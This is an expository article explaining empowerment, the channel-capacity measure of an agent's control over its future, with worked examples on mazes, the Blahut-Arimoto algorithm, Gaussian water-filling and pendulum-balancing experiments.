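# Empowerment and higher-order empowerment: information-theoretic measures of an agent's control over its future

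## What is empowerment, and what does it measure?

Empowerment measures how much control an agent has over its own future. Consider a robot in a maze of square cells. At each time step it can move north, east, south or west, or stay put, and a move into a wall leaves it in place. In a dead end, it can either stay in its cell or move to the only open neighbouring cell, so there are two cells it could occupy after one step. At a crossroads there are five. Most people would agree that the robot has more control at the crossroads, even though it is the same robot in both places and nobody has told it where to go. Its empowerment is 1 bit in the dead end and about 2.32 bits at the crossroads.

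Empowerment is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry into its later states, given its current state. Defining it exactly requires a few terms from reinforcement learning and information theory.

### Agents, states, policies and rewards

An agent is anything that senses and acts, such as a robot, an animal or a program. A state is a full description of the agent's situation at one moment, which for the maze robot is the cell it stands in. An action is one of the moves available to the agent. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, such as "at a crossroads, go north seven times in ten". A reward is a number that a designer attaches to an outcome, such as +1 for reaching the exit. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which agents use trial and error to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible.

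*Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* (Chen and Prokopenko, 2025) describes the interaction between an agent and the world as a loop. The state of the world determines what the agent's sensors register. That reading updates the agent's memory, and the policy picks an action based on the memory. The action and the current state of the world then produce the next state, possibly with some randomness, and the loop repeats. Empowerment concerns the part of the loop that runs from the actions through the world and back to the sensors.

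### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is before anyone has seen it. For a variable $X$ that takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$,

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

A flip of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a draw from eight equally likely outcomes has 3 bits, and a flip of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits.

Mutual information is the average amount by which that uncertainty shrinks when one learns the value of some other variable:

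$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X),$$

where $H(Y\mid X)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains for someone who knows $X$. Suppose a panel has a red button, a green button and a lamp. The lamp shows the colour of the pressed button nine times in ten and the wrong colour otherwise. If a person presses the two buttons equally often, the lamp's colour has 1 bit of entropy. Someone who saw which button went down is still 0.47 bits unsure of the colour, so the mutual information between button and lamp is 0.53 bits.

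If the person presses red nine times in ten, the mutual information falls to 0.21 bits, even though the panel has not changed. If they never press green, it falls to zero. In information theory, a channel is an input, an output and a fixed set of probabilities that link them. Its capacity is the largest mutual information that any choice of input probabilities can achieve. The panel's capacity is 0.53 bits, which the person achieves by pressing both buttons equally often. Unlike mutual information, capacity depends only on the panel and not on the person's habits.

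### The n-step definition

In 2005 three researchers at the University of Hertfordshire proposed treating an agent's body and surroundings as a channel of this kind. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, took a sequence of $n$ actions as the input and the reading of the agent's sensor $n$ steps later as the output, and gave the name empowerment to the capacity. In the form now usual, with the starting state written in, the definition is

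$$E_n(s) = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n;\, S_{t+n} \mid S_t = s).$$

Here $s$ is the state at time $t$, $n$ is the horizon, $A^n$ is the sequence of actions from $t$ to $t+n-1$, and $S_{t+n}$ is the resulting state. The maximum is over all probability distributions on action sequences. The sequences are open-loop, meaning the agent chooses one in advance and carries it out without observing what happens along the way. Other versions let the agent react to what it observes, or use an outcome other than $S_{t+n}$.

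The 2005 formula had no "given $s$" in it, although the maze maps in the same paper show a separate value for every starting cell. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) made the dependence on the state explicit in *Keep Your Options Open*. Suppose half the light switches in a house are upside down, and a visitor observes only whether the light is on. Averaged over all the rooms, a switch's position gives no information about the light, so the visitor's empowerment is 0 bits. In any particular room, the position determines whether the light is on, so the visitor's empowerment is 1 bit. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) note in *Empowerment* that a value computed by lumping all states together can be zero even when the average of the state-by-state values is not.

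One reason to maximize over the probabilities of actions is that empowerment is supposed to describe what a situation offers, regardless of the agent's habits. A person who never presses green, for example, still has that option. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) describes the calculation as keeping the probabilities of observations given actions fixed and varying only the probabilities of the actions.

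Another reason is that actions can duplicate each other. Say three corridors leave a room and two of them end in the same hall. An agent that picks evenly among the corridors ends up in that hall two times in three, so its choice carries 0.92 bits of information about where it ends up. If it takes the third corridor half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time, the result is exactly 1 bit, as it should be for two reachable places.

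Mutual information is symmetric, so it does not show whether one variable controls the other. If a man opens his umbrella whenever it rains, umbrella and rain share plenty of information, but he does not control the weather, and the link would disappear if he opened the umbrella at random. Klyubin and colleagues point out that capacity presupposes complete control over the input, which gives it a direction from cause to effect. They therefore describe the agent in the definition as having "free will", meaning that, for the purposes of the measurement, its actions do not depend on anything it has sensed.

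### When nothing is left to chance

In a deterministic world, where each sequence of actions leads to exactly one state, the formula collapses into a count. Salge and colleagues give the derivation, which takes three steps. Someone who knows the actions knows the outcome, so $H(S_{t+n}\mid A^n)=0$ and the mutual information is simply $H(S_{t+n})$. Entropy is highest when all the possible outcomes are equally likely. And the agent can always make them so, by choosing one sequence for each reachable state and giving those sequences equal probability. Hence

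$$E_n(s) = \log_2 N,$$

where $N$ is the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach in $n$ steps. If $N$ is 1, empowerment is 0 bits, because whatever the agent does makes no difference. Two states give 1 bit, eight give 3, and each doubling of the options adds one more bit.

Klyubin and colleagues calculated that the maze robot can reach $2n^2+2n+1$ cells in $n$ steps on a grid without walls. That is 5 cells after one step, 13 after two and 61 after five. The 61 cells correspond to 5.93 bits. The robot has $5^5 = 3125$ different sequences of five actions, but most of them are different routes to the same cells. Counting sequences instead of cells would give 11.6 bits.

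In a walled ten-by-ten maze, five-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits. Undoing the logarithm gives 11 reachable places from the most cramped cell and 46 from the best one. With a horizon of $n=1$, only the walls right next to the robot affect the value, but with a larger $n$ it begins to reflect how central the cell is. Counting outcomes also requires a stated resolution, because the number of distinguishable outcomes has no upper limit when positions and actions are continuous and free of noise. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) mentions this complication in its own definition.

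### Why anyone wanted such a number

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv were dissatisfied with utility functions, the formulas that tell an adaptive system which situations to prefer, because engineers had to design and tweak a new one for each system and task. Living things partly solve this problem through homeostasis, the regulation of quantities such as body temperature and blood sugar. The mechanism is general, but each branch of the animal kingdom has evolved its own list of quantities to regulate. The three researchers wanted a function that would apply to any agent, whatever its body, and that the agent could work out from its immediate surroundings without complete knowledge of the world.

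Their examples are varied, but each involves something that gives an agent more options. Strategy in the board game Othello improved greatly when players discovered "mobility", the number of moves open to a player. Other things being equal, the player with more mobility tends to do better. *Empowerment*, the other 2005 paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, also gives the examples of the concentration of sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank in its group and the money in a person's bank account. Sugar gives the bacterium time to move somewhere better, rank gives the chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money lets the person do more things.

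Empowerment is defined as a channel capacity, rather than a count of available actions like the one Othello players use, because information theory can handle two cases that a count can't. An agent might have a hundred actions that all lead to the same outcome, or one action that leads to a different outcome each time.

They summarized the resulting advice as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." The opening condition limits empowerment to guiding an agent when nothing more pressing is at hand. They also conjectured that evolution has equipped animals with something like this drive, which their examples illustrate but do not test.

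### Control that the agent can sense

In the original definition, empowerment counts only influence that the agent can perceive. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that a patient can make a particular neuron fire at will. If the patient never perceives any effect of the firing, directly or indirectly, this ability adds nothing to the patient's empowerment, even though the surgeon can observe it.

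They needed a rule of this kind because whether two actions have different results depends on what one looks at. Turning a page with the left hand has the same result as turning it with the right if only the visible page matters, but a different result if the feeling in the hands matters too. They use the agent's own sensors to determine whether results differ, following the psychologist James Gibson, who held that animals encounter the world in terms of what they can perceive and do there.

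An agent's empowerment depends on what its sensor reports. Klyubin and colleagues showed this by putting a box that the robot could push on the open grid and changing only the sensor. When the sensor reports only the robot's position, five-step empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, the same as without the box. When it also reports the box's position, empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, which corresponds to roughly 220 combinations of where the robot and the box can end up.

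Much later work drops the sensor and counts states directly, treating $S_{t+n}$ in the formula as a state. According to *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026), the two measures are equal in a deterministic world exactly when the sensors give a different reading for each reachable state that the best choice of actions uses. If the robot can reach eight cells but sees only whether the floor is black or white, its control over its state is 3 bits and over its observations at most 1 bit.

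### Control that the agent need not use

Empowerment describes what an agent could do, regardless of what it will do. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) gives the example that a car with a full tank has more empowerment than one with an empty tank, even if both stay parked. Klyubin and colleagues (2008) suggested imagining the agent without whatever makes its decisions and studying the "empty shell" that remains, which is the body in its surroundings.

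Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, describe the action probabilities that achieve the maximum as a device for scoring the state, not a model of how anyone will behave. These probabilities are easy to mistake for a policy. An agent that seeks empowerment moves to a cell from which it could reach many others, rather than choosing actions that make every reachable cell equally likely.

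In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) distinguish being in control from exerting control. A hiker who climbs to a summit and stays there, with every trail still open, is in control, while one who sets off down a trail of her choosing is exerting control. Potential empowerment is the most control that any behaviour could give from a state, and effective empowerment is the control that a particular set of behaviours actually gives from that state. Effective empowerment can equal potential empowerment but never exceed it.

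What an agent can do may also differ from what it thinks it can do. A prisoner who has never tried his unlocked cell door has options he does not know about. *Active Inference* (2026) calls empowerment "objective" when it is computed from how the world really works and "subjective" when it is computed from the agent's beliefs about the world.

### Neither curiosity nor reward

Empowerment is an intrinsic motivation, a drive that an agent computes from its own situation or experience instead of receiving it from outside. Curiosity is the best-known intrinsic motivation. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) contrast measures of curiosity, which reward an agent for novelty, learning or prediction errors, with empowerment, which rewards it for control. Empowerment gives an agent with many options no reason to explore, even if it knows little about what lies further away.

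Reward singles out the outcomes somebody wants, whereas empowerment depends only on the agent's sensors, its actions and how its world responds. Seeking empowerment still gives an agent some sensible preferences that nobody specified. If a predator eats the robot, every later action has the same effect, so its empowerment is 0 bits. Klyubin and colleagues proposed handling danger this way, with no separate penalty for dying.

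But empowerment doesn't measure how valuable the options are. In one of the 2005 thought experiments, an animal lives in total darkness and can produce a flash that its own eyes detect. Selection for empowerment would preserve both the eyes and the flash, whether or not the flash was useful. Conversely, Salge and colleagues warn that an agent maximising empowerment will not seek out a goal that lies in a state with few options. For example, the robot would have no reason to go to the exit of the maze if it were at the end of a blind alley.

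## How is empowerment calculated when the agent knows how its world works?

In a deterministic world, calculating empowerment means counting the states the agent can reach. Chance complicates this because different actions can sometimes lead to the same outcome. A robot with slippery wheels, for example, might end up in the northern cell whether it tried to go north or east. Calculating its empowerment requires the probability $p(s'\mid s,a)$ of each outcome $s'$ for each action or action sequence $a$, and a search for the action probabilities that maximize the mutual information between actions and outcomes. An agent that doesn't know the outcome probabilities must learn from samples. Even when the agent knows them, the search can take a lot of computation.

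### The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm

There is usually no formula for the best action probabilities. In 1972 Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto separately published an algorithm that finds them for a channel with a finite number of inputs.

Suppose an agent stands between two rooms and has three actions. L always leads to the left room, R always leads to the right room, and "toss" leads to each room with probability one half. Because the agent can reach only two rooms, its empowerment can't be more than 1 bit. It achieves 1 bit by choosing L and R equally often and never tossing.

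1. Give every action the same probability, here 1/3.
2. Work out the average outcome, $q(s') = \sum_a p(a)\,p(s'\mid s,a)$. Here it is one half for each room.
3. For each action, compute how far its own outcomes differ from the average outcome:

$$d(a) = \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\,\log_2\frac{p(s'\mid s,a)}{q(s')}.$$

4. Multiply each action's probability by $2^{d(a)}$, rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and go back to step 2.

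In the first round, L always leads to the left room, which has probability one half in the average outcome distribution, so $d(L)=\log_2 2=1$ bit. By the same calculation, $d(R)$ is also 1 bit. The toss has the same outcome distribution as the average, so its $d$ is 0. The current estimate of empowerment is the average of these three values weighted by the action probabilities, which is 2/3 of a bit. Step 4 then doubles the weights of L and R and keeps the toss's weight the same, giving 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, which become 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 when rescaled to sum to 1.

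| Times reweighted | L | R | Toss | Estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.111 | 0.889 |
| 3 | 0.471 | 0.471 | 0.059 | 0.941 |
| 4 | 0.485 | 0.485 | 0.030 | 0.970 |

The weight of the toss halves relative to L in every round but never reaches zero, so the estimate approaches 1 bit without reaching it. The calculation therefore needs a stopping rule. In the experiments for *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, Jung, Polani and Stone (2012) stopped once the estimate changed by less than 0.00001 between rounds, or after 150 rounds. The current estimate and the largest $d(a)$ also bound the error, because the true capacity always lies between them. In the example, the largest $d(a)$ is 1 bit from the start.

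Repeated reweighting doesn't get stuck on a wrong answer because the problem is concave, as *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) notes. This means that mutual information, as a function of the action probabilities, has no lesser peaks. Every action should start with a probability above zero, however. Salge and colleagues point out that the algorithm can never bring back an action that starts at zero, since it updates each probability by multiplying it.

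The empowerment of each state can also be calculated separately, because it depends only on where the agent's actions lead from that state. In value iteration, a standard method of reinforcement learning, by contrast, the value of a state depends on the values of its neighbours, so a computer has to pass over the whole world repeatedly.

### Why equal probabilities mislead

Stopping after step 3 of the first round gives the mutual information under equal probabilities, which can be far below the empowerment. This value takes one pass to compute and requires no search. Jung and colleagues give the example of an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If the agent picks evenly, it ends up in the first state 99 times in 100, so knowing which action it took barely helps to predict the outcome. They put the mutual information at about 0.05 nats, where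 a nat is the unit that results from using natural logarithms and equals 1.44 bits. The more exact figure is 0.056 nats, or 0.08 bits. The empowerment is 0.69 nats, or 1 bit, because the agent can choose between two states.

One round of reweighting corrects the error. The lone action has $d=\log_2 100=6.64$ bits, so step 4 multiplies its weight by 100, while the weights of the other 99 barely change. After rescaling, the lone action has probability one half and the others share the remaining half. In every deterministic world, one round gives each reachable state the same total probability, however many actions lead to it.

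Giving every action sequence the same probability becomes more misleading as the horizon grows. Jung and colleagues also work through a world with three states, one of which is a trap that the agent can't leave. From one of the other states, the agent can choose between two distinct outcomes at every horizon they tried, so its empowerment stays at 1 bit. But many of the longer sequences end in the trap, so with equal probabilities on all 32 five-step sequences, the mutual information is only 0.19 bits. Someone relying on that number would wrongly conclude that the agent loses nearly all its control by planning further ahead.

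One test of the full calculation used the taxi problem, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning. A taxi drives around a five-by-five grid, picks up a passenger at one of four marked places and delivers the passenger to another. Each attempted move has a 20 per cent chance of turning into a random one. Three-step empowerment ranged from about 1.55 to 2.75 nats, or 2.2 to 4.0 bits. It was generally high in the middle of the grid and low in the corners, but it rose around the place where a passenger was waiting and, once the passenger was in the car, around the destination. The program had not been told that the goal was to pick up passengers. Empowerment rose near those places because the taxi can pick up or drop off a passenger only there.

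### The cost of looking further ahead

An agent with five actions has $5^n$ sequences of $n$ actions, or nearly 10 million for ten steps and about 30 billion for fifteen. The version of the algorithm that Jung and colleagues used compares every sequence with every other, so the computation in each round grows with the square of the number of sequences. With five actions, each extra step multiplies the computation by 25.

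In a deterministic world, a program can avoid tracking every action sequence. Once two sequences reach the same cell, it makes no difference how they got there, so the program only needs to track the cell. On an open grid, the maze robot can reach only 221 cells in ten steps, so they are easy to count. In a noisy world, two sequences rarely have exactly the same outcome probabilities, so the program can merge far fewer of them.

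One way to look further ahead is to make each action last longer. In two of their experiments, Jung and colleagues held each chosen action constant for four simulation steps, so the same number of sequences covered four times as much time. However, the calculation then ignores everything the agent could do by switching actions sooner.

Another remedy is to discard most of the action sequences. *Self-Motivated Composition of Strategic Action Policies* (Anthony, 2017) describes one such method, "impoverished empowerment", which Anthony developed with Polani and Nehaniv. The method first computes ordinary empowerment for a short horizon. It then sorts the sequences into a few groups with similar outcomes and keeps the sequence in each group that contributes most to empowerment. In a grid with walls and four moves, this cut the $4^6=4096$ six-step sequences to 4.

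The retained sequences can serve as starting points for a longer search. To look fifteen steps ahead, Anthony's program examined all 1,024 five-step sequences and kept 16. It then extended each of those by every possible five-step sequence, kept 16 of the results, and repeated this process once more. In total it examined 33,792 sequences, compared with more than a billion for the full search.

When the program could keep only a few sequences, it favoured those whose end point no other sequence reaches, such as six steps in a straight line. It first dropped sequences that ended in the middle, where an agent can arrive by many routes. Anthony also found that sequences that started in different directions could later converge, so several of the 16 sequences it kept ended almost next to each other. Noise helped with a similar problem in a shorter, four-step test. When each action had a 5 per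 cent chance of being replaced by a random one, sequences with nearby end points became easy to confuse, so the program chose four sequences that went through four different doors.

Keeping only four sequences also caps the measured empowerment at 2 bits, so a state with eight options can get the same value as one with eighty. Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv accepted this limit and used the method to pick out promising action sequences rather than to measure how good a state is.

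Even with unlimited computing power, a longer horizon isn't always better. Salge and colleagues consider an agent that looks a hundred steps ahead in a maze of a hundred cells. If it can reach any cell from any other in that time, its empowerment is $\log_2 100 = 6.64$ bits everywhere, so a dead end scores the same as a crossroads. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after beings so powerful that every situation looks the same to them.

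### Continuous worlds

Positions, speeds and forces vary continuously, so each has infinitely many possible values. These values can be divided into bins, with each bin treated as a state, but the edges of the bins can make an agent seem to have control it doesn't have. Salge and colleagues give the example of an agent that moves along a line in steps of 0.2, with positions rounded to whole numbers. From 1.0 it can get to 0.8 or 1.2, which both round to 1. From 1.5 it can get to 1.3 or 1.7, which round to 1 and 2. The agent seems to have more control at 1.5, although the line is the same everywhere.

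Jung and colleagues avoided binning the outcomes. They kept a finite list of actions, assumed that the outcomes of each sequence follow a bell curve around a central state, and replaced the sum in $d(a)$ with an average over 200 random draws from that curve. The number of sequences is still a problem with this method. If the actions are also continuous and the noise follows a bell curve, an exact formula gives the empowerment without listing any sequences.

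Take the simplest case, in which the agent picks a number $A$ and the outcome is

$$S = A + Z,$$

where $Z$ is Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise with mean zero and variance $N$. The agent can't use arbitrarily large numbers, so assume that the average of $A^2$ is at most $P$, which engineers call the power. For continuous variables, differential entropy, written $h$, takes the place of entropy. It can be negative and has no meaning as a count of bits, but the difference between two differential entropies is an ordinary mutual information. The derivation goes like this:

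- Someone who knows $A$ is uncertain only about the noise, so $I(A;S)=h(S)-h(Z)$.
- A Gaussian variable with variance $v$ has differential entropy $\tfrac12\log_2(2\pi e v)$. For the noise this is $\tfrac12\log_2(2\pi e N)$.
- The variance of $S$ is at most $P+N$, and no distribution with a given variance has more entropy than the Gaussian. So $h(S)$ is at most $\tfrac12\log_2(2\pi e(P+N))$, and the agent reaches this by drawing $A$ from a Gaussian with variance $P$.

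Subtracting one from the other leaves

$$E = \tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{P}{N}\right).$$

With $P=15$ and $N=1$, empowerment is half of $\log_2 16$, or 2 bits, the same as for four distinguishable outcomes. Four is also the ratio of the outcomes' standard deviation, which is 4, to the noise's, which is 1.

### Without noise, empowerment is infinite

Empowerment grows without limit as the noise variance $N$ shrinks. With $P$ still at 15, it is 5.3 bits when $N$ is 0.01 and 8.6 bits when $N$ is 0.0001. Each tenfold reduction in the noise's standard deviation adds about 3.3 bits. With no noise, empowerment would be infinite, because the agent could encode any amount of information in the decimal places of a single number and read it back from the outcome.

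Real sensors and motors always have some noise, but computer simulations often have none. Salge and colleagues explain that, with a finite list of actions, nearly every sequence then leads to a slightly different state. Empowerment is finite but useless, because it is the logarithm of the number of sequences wherever the agent is. Researchers therefore add noise by hand. Jung and colleagues note that with too little noise every outcome counts as distinct, and with too much the effects of different actions become indistinguishable. They had no better way to choose the amount than trial and error, and had to set it, the horizon and the length of a time step separately for each system.

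Empowerment can still be used to rank states even when its value diverges. *C-STEP* (2026) splits the empowerment of an agent with a small amount of Gaussian noise into two terms. The first depends on the state and is the largest differential entropy that the agent's actions can give to the outcome. The second depends only on the noise and grows without limit as the noise vanishes, but it is the same in every state, so the agent can drop it when comparing states. This works as long as the noise is equally large everywhere, which is not the case for a robot that slips on ice but grips on carpet.

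### Several dimensions and water-filling

An agent usually has several things to adjust and several quantities to influence. In the linear case the outcome is $S = TA + Z$, where $A$ and $S$ are now lists of numbers and $T$ is a matrix giving the effect of each action on each part of the outcome. A technique from linear algebra, the singular value decomposition, rewrites any such matrix as a set of separate channels that don't interfere with each other. Channel $i$ multiplies its input by a gain $\sigma_i$. If the noise has variance $N$ in every direction, then

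$$E = \max_{P_1+P_2+\dots\,\le\,P}\ \sum_i \tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{\sigma_i^2P_i}{N}\right).$$

The gain has a square because doubling an amplitude quadruples the power. (Some papers on empowerment print the singular value without the square, which is correct only if the symbol already stands for the squared value.)

The total power $P$ is then divided among the channels by a method called water-filling. It works like pouring an amount of water $P$ into a tank whose floor has height $N/\sigma_i^2$ under channel $i$, so the floor is lower under stronger channels. The depth of the water above each channel is the power that channel should get.

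For example, take $N=1$ and two channels with squared gains of 4 and 1, which put the floors at 0.25 and 1. The first 0.75 units of power all go to the strong channel and give 1 bit. Any further power is split equally between the two channels. With 2.75 units in total, the water level is 2, so the strong channel gets 1.75 units and the weak one gets 1. They carry 1.5 and 0.5 bits, for a total of 2 bits. Putting all the power into the strong channel would have given only 1.79 bits, because each additional unit of power in a channel adds less capacity than the one before.

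Few real systems are linear, but many are nearly linear for small pushes. Salge, Glackin and Polani applied the Gaussian formula to such systems in 2012, obtaining the matrix either from the equations of motion or by fitting a line to samples. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) still uses the same method. It treats the actions as small disturbances of what would have happened anyway, assumes they are Gaussian, adds noise at the sensor and applies water-filling.

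Salge and colleagues say the approximation is fast but has some drawbacks. It blurs abrupt changes that empowerment is otherwise good at detecting, such as the moment a robot gets close enough to a box to push it. A limit on average power is also a strange way to describe a motor, which normally has a hard maximum. They knew of no direct method for computing the capacity in several dimensions with hard limits.

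Another shortcut is to use neural networks for the search. Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015), in *Efficient Empowerment*, replaced the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm with a network that outputs the mean and variance of the actions, and estimated the average outcome by passing both through the model of the world. They tested the method on a simulated pendulum and found that empowerment was highest when the pendulum was upright and still.

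### Balancing pendulums

The pendulum has become the standard test for these methods because people already know what a good controller does with one, so they can check whether a controller that maximises empowerment does the same. Klyubin and colleagues first tried this in 2008, with a pole hinged to a cart on a track. They gave the controller the physics of the system and no goal apart from empowerment.

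All these controllers act greedily. At each moment the program predicts the next state for each available action, computes each state's empowerment and takes the action that leads to the highest empowerment. The actions used to compute a state's empowerment are therefore separate from those the agent carries out. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) treats this as a discrepancy and proposes a single distribution of actions for both computing empowerment and acting.

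Jung and colleagues simulated three systems. The first was a pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it directly, so it had to swing back and forth to build up energy. The program considered all 125 sequences of three actions. Starting from hanging straight down, the pendulum swung up and stayed balanced for the rest of the 20-second run. They then computed the best possible controller for the explicit goal of getting upright as fast as possible, and the pendulum behaved almost identically under that controller.

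The second was a bicycle moving at constant speed. It counted as fallen once it leaned more than 12 degrees, and its empowerment was then zero. The controller kept the bicycle up for 20 seconds from a wide range of starting positions, and many of the failures began in positions from which no controller could have recovered. In one case, the bicycle stayed up after a push to one side but fell after the mirror-image push to the other, because the calculation used too few random samples.

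The third system, the acrobot, resembles a gymnast hanging from a bar who can exert force only at the hips. With 243 sequences of five actions each, it swung up into a handstand and stayed there.

These results show that empowerment can single out the states people would choose as goals, but the experiments relied on some knowledge of those goals. The acrobot's two basic actions, full force one way or the other, can't hold a handstand, so Jung and colleagues added a third action, "balance", which took its forces from a conventional controller designed for the handstand. This action is useful only very close to that position, so empowerment still had to get the acrobot there, but the acrobot needed the added action to stay there. They also chose for each system the shortest horizon that produced the desired effect.

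### Empowerment and sensitivity

Why should the upright position have the most empowerment? Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, trace it to how strongly the system responds to small pushes. They first follow the path the system would take if the agent did nothing. Then they compute how much a tiny push at time $r$ would change the state at a later time $s$:

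$$\frac{\partial x_s}{\partial a_r} = J_{s-1}\,J_{s-2}\cdots J_{r+1}\;g(x_r).$$

Here $g(x_r)$ is the immediate effect of the push, and each $J_k$ is a matrix that describes how one time step stretches or shrinks a small deviation. Combining these results for every moment at which the agent could push gives the matrix $T$ in the previous section's formula, and water-filling then gives the empowerment. The matrix grows in proportion to the number of time steps, whereas a list of action sequences would grow exponentially.

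For a pendulum, this calculation is simple enough to do by hand. A slight deviation from upright grows exponentially because gravity pulls the pendulum further over, whereas gravity pulls a hanging pendulum back. If the pendulum is one metre long, a small kick displaces it 2.3 times as far after half a second when it starts upright as when it starts hanging down. The gains in the water-filling formula are therefore larger at the top, which makes empowerment larger there too.

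Specialists in dynamical systems measure this kind of stretching with Lyapunov exponents, the long-run rates at which two nearly identical starting points move apart. Tiomkin and colleagues show that counting only the directions in which the agent can push, and letting the horizon go to infinity, gives a related quantity they call control Lyapunov exponents. In their account, maximising empowerment drives a system towards its most sensitive states, where a weak agent can make the biggest difference.

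The simulated pendulum weighed 1 kilogram and was 1 metre long, and the agent could apply at most 1 newton metre of torque. Gravity exerts almost ten times that torque when the pendulum is horizontal. Looking only half a second ahead, the controller applied its maximum torque for about 13 seconds until the pendulum was upright, then held it there with very small torques. The same method balanced a double pendulum with a motor only at the joint between its links, and a pole on a cart ten times as heavy as the pole.

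Greedy control works here, which is a little surprising because an agent that climbs towards the nearest peak in empowerment can get stuck on a small one. This happens easily in a maze, where the robot can stop in any cell, but a moving pendulum has to keep moving. Salge and colleagues observed that when every available action reduced the pendulum's empowerment, it sometimes passed through these lower states and came out near a higher peak. They didn't know which systems have this property. Tiomkin and colleagues doubt that greedy control would be enough for something as complex as a humanoid robot, and suggest combining empowerment with specific goals and with learning.

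The result that the pendulum balances upright also depends on the motor being weak. When Salge and colleagues raised the power limit in their linear approximation, a new ridge of high empowerment appeared around the lower resting position, and in some of those cases the pendulum stayed at the bottom. Water-filling explains how this can happen. Suppose one state offers a single channel with a squared gain of 15 and another offers two channels with squared gains of 3 each, again with $N=1$. With 1 unit of power, the first state is better, at 2 bits against 1.3. With 17 units, the second is better, at 4.7 bits against 4. As power increases, the number of directions in which an agent can push becomes more important relative to how far its pushes go in the best one. With a powerful enough motor, the agent can reach any position from the bottom without balancing first.

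## Which actions and which outcomes should the measure count?

Researchers use the word "empowerment" for a family of measures. Every member of the family gives the number of bits that an agent's choices can carry into what happens next. But as Ji and colleagues observe in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, earlier work differs on what counts as a choice and on when to look at the result. To get a definite number, one has to decide:

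- what the agent chooses, which could be one action, a fixed sequence of actions, or a way of behaving that responds to events
- when to read the outcome, which could be at the end, at a random moment, or all the way along
- which variables to read, which could be everything in the world or only part of it.

These decisions can change which of two states has more empowerment.

### Reacting to what happens

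The simplest choice is a single action. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines empowerment as the capacity from one action to the next state. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) also uses single actions, but measures how much information each one gives about a state further in the future and adds up the results over time, giving later ones less weight. The original definition uses a sequence of $n$ actions that the agent fixes in advance. Because this ignores the agent's ability to respond to what happens along the way, the agent may seem to have much less control than it does.

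In a simple game, an agent watches a fair coin land (heads is 1, tails is 0) and then presses button 0 or button 1. A lamp lights if the button and the coin differ, and otherwise stays dark. This operation is called XOR, so the final state of the lamp is $a$ XOR $X$, where $a$ is the button and $X$ is the coin.

If the agent commits to a button before the coin toss, the lamp lights half the time whichever button it picks, so open-loop empowerment is 0 bits. If the agent sees the coin first, it can always light the lamp by pressing the button that differs from the coin, or keep it dark by pressing the one that matches. Closed-loop empowerment, which lets actions depend on what the agent has observed so far, is therefore 1 bit.

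It's less obvious what the channel's input should be in the closed-loop case. One solution is to use the agent's plan, because the lamp depends on the plan and not only on the button. Suppose the agent decides at random whether it wants light or darkness, and then presses accordingly. Because the coin is fair, it presses each button half the time when it wants light and half the time when it wants darkness, so someone who learned only which button it pressed would know nothing about the lamp.

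### Potential and effective empowerment

A skill is a closed-loop policy with a label $z$. The lamp game has two useful skills, "light the lamp" and "keep it dark". If $\pi$ stands for a whole set of skills, $Z$ for the label of the one the agent picks, and $S_+$ for the later state, then

$$E_{\text{eff}}(\pi,s)=I^{\pi}(Z;\,S_+\mid S_0=s),\qquad E_{\text{pot}}(s)=\max_{\pi}E_{\text{eff}}(\pi,s).$$

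The first quantity is effective empowerment and the second is potential empowerment. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues choose each label with equal probability. This loses no generality, because several labels in a set of skills can refer to the same behaviour.

Suppose an agent stands in a hall with doors to four rooms and has learned four skills, but two of them lead to the same room. If it picks a skill uniformly at random, it ends up in that room half the time and in each of two others a quarter of the time, so its effective empowerment is 1.5 bits. Its potential empowerment is 2 bits, because a better set of skills would reach all four rooms.

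Once the world, the available behaviours and the relevant variables are fixed, potential empowerment depends only on the state. Effective empowerment also depends on the agent's skills, so two agents in the same hall can have different effective empowerment. Philippe Capdepuy drew this distinction between potential and actual information flow in his doctoral thesis, *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* (Capdepuy, 2010). *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* calls the single-action version of effective empowerment "on-policy empowerment".

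### Directed information

Capdepuy allowed for feedback in another way, with a quantity that the information theorist James Massey introduced in 1990. The directed information from a sequence of actions $A_1,\dots,A_n$ to a sequence of observations $O_1,\dots,O_n$ is

$$I(A_{1:n}\to O_{1:n})=\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(A_{1:i};\,O_i\mid O_{1:i-1}).$$

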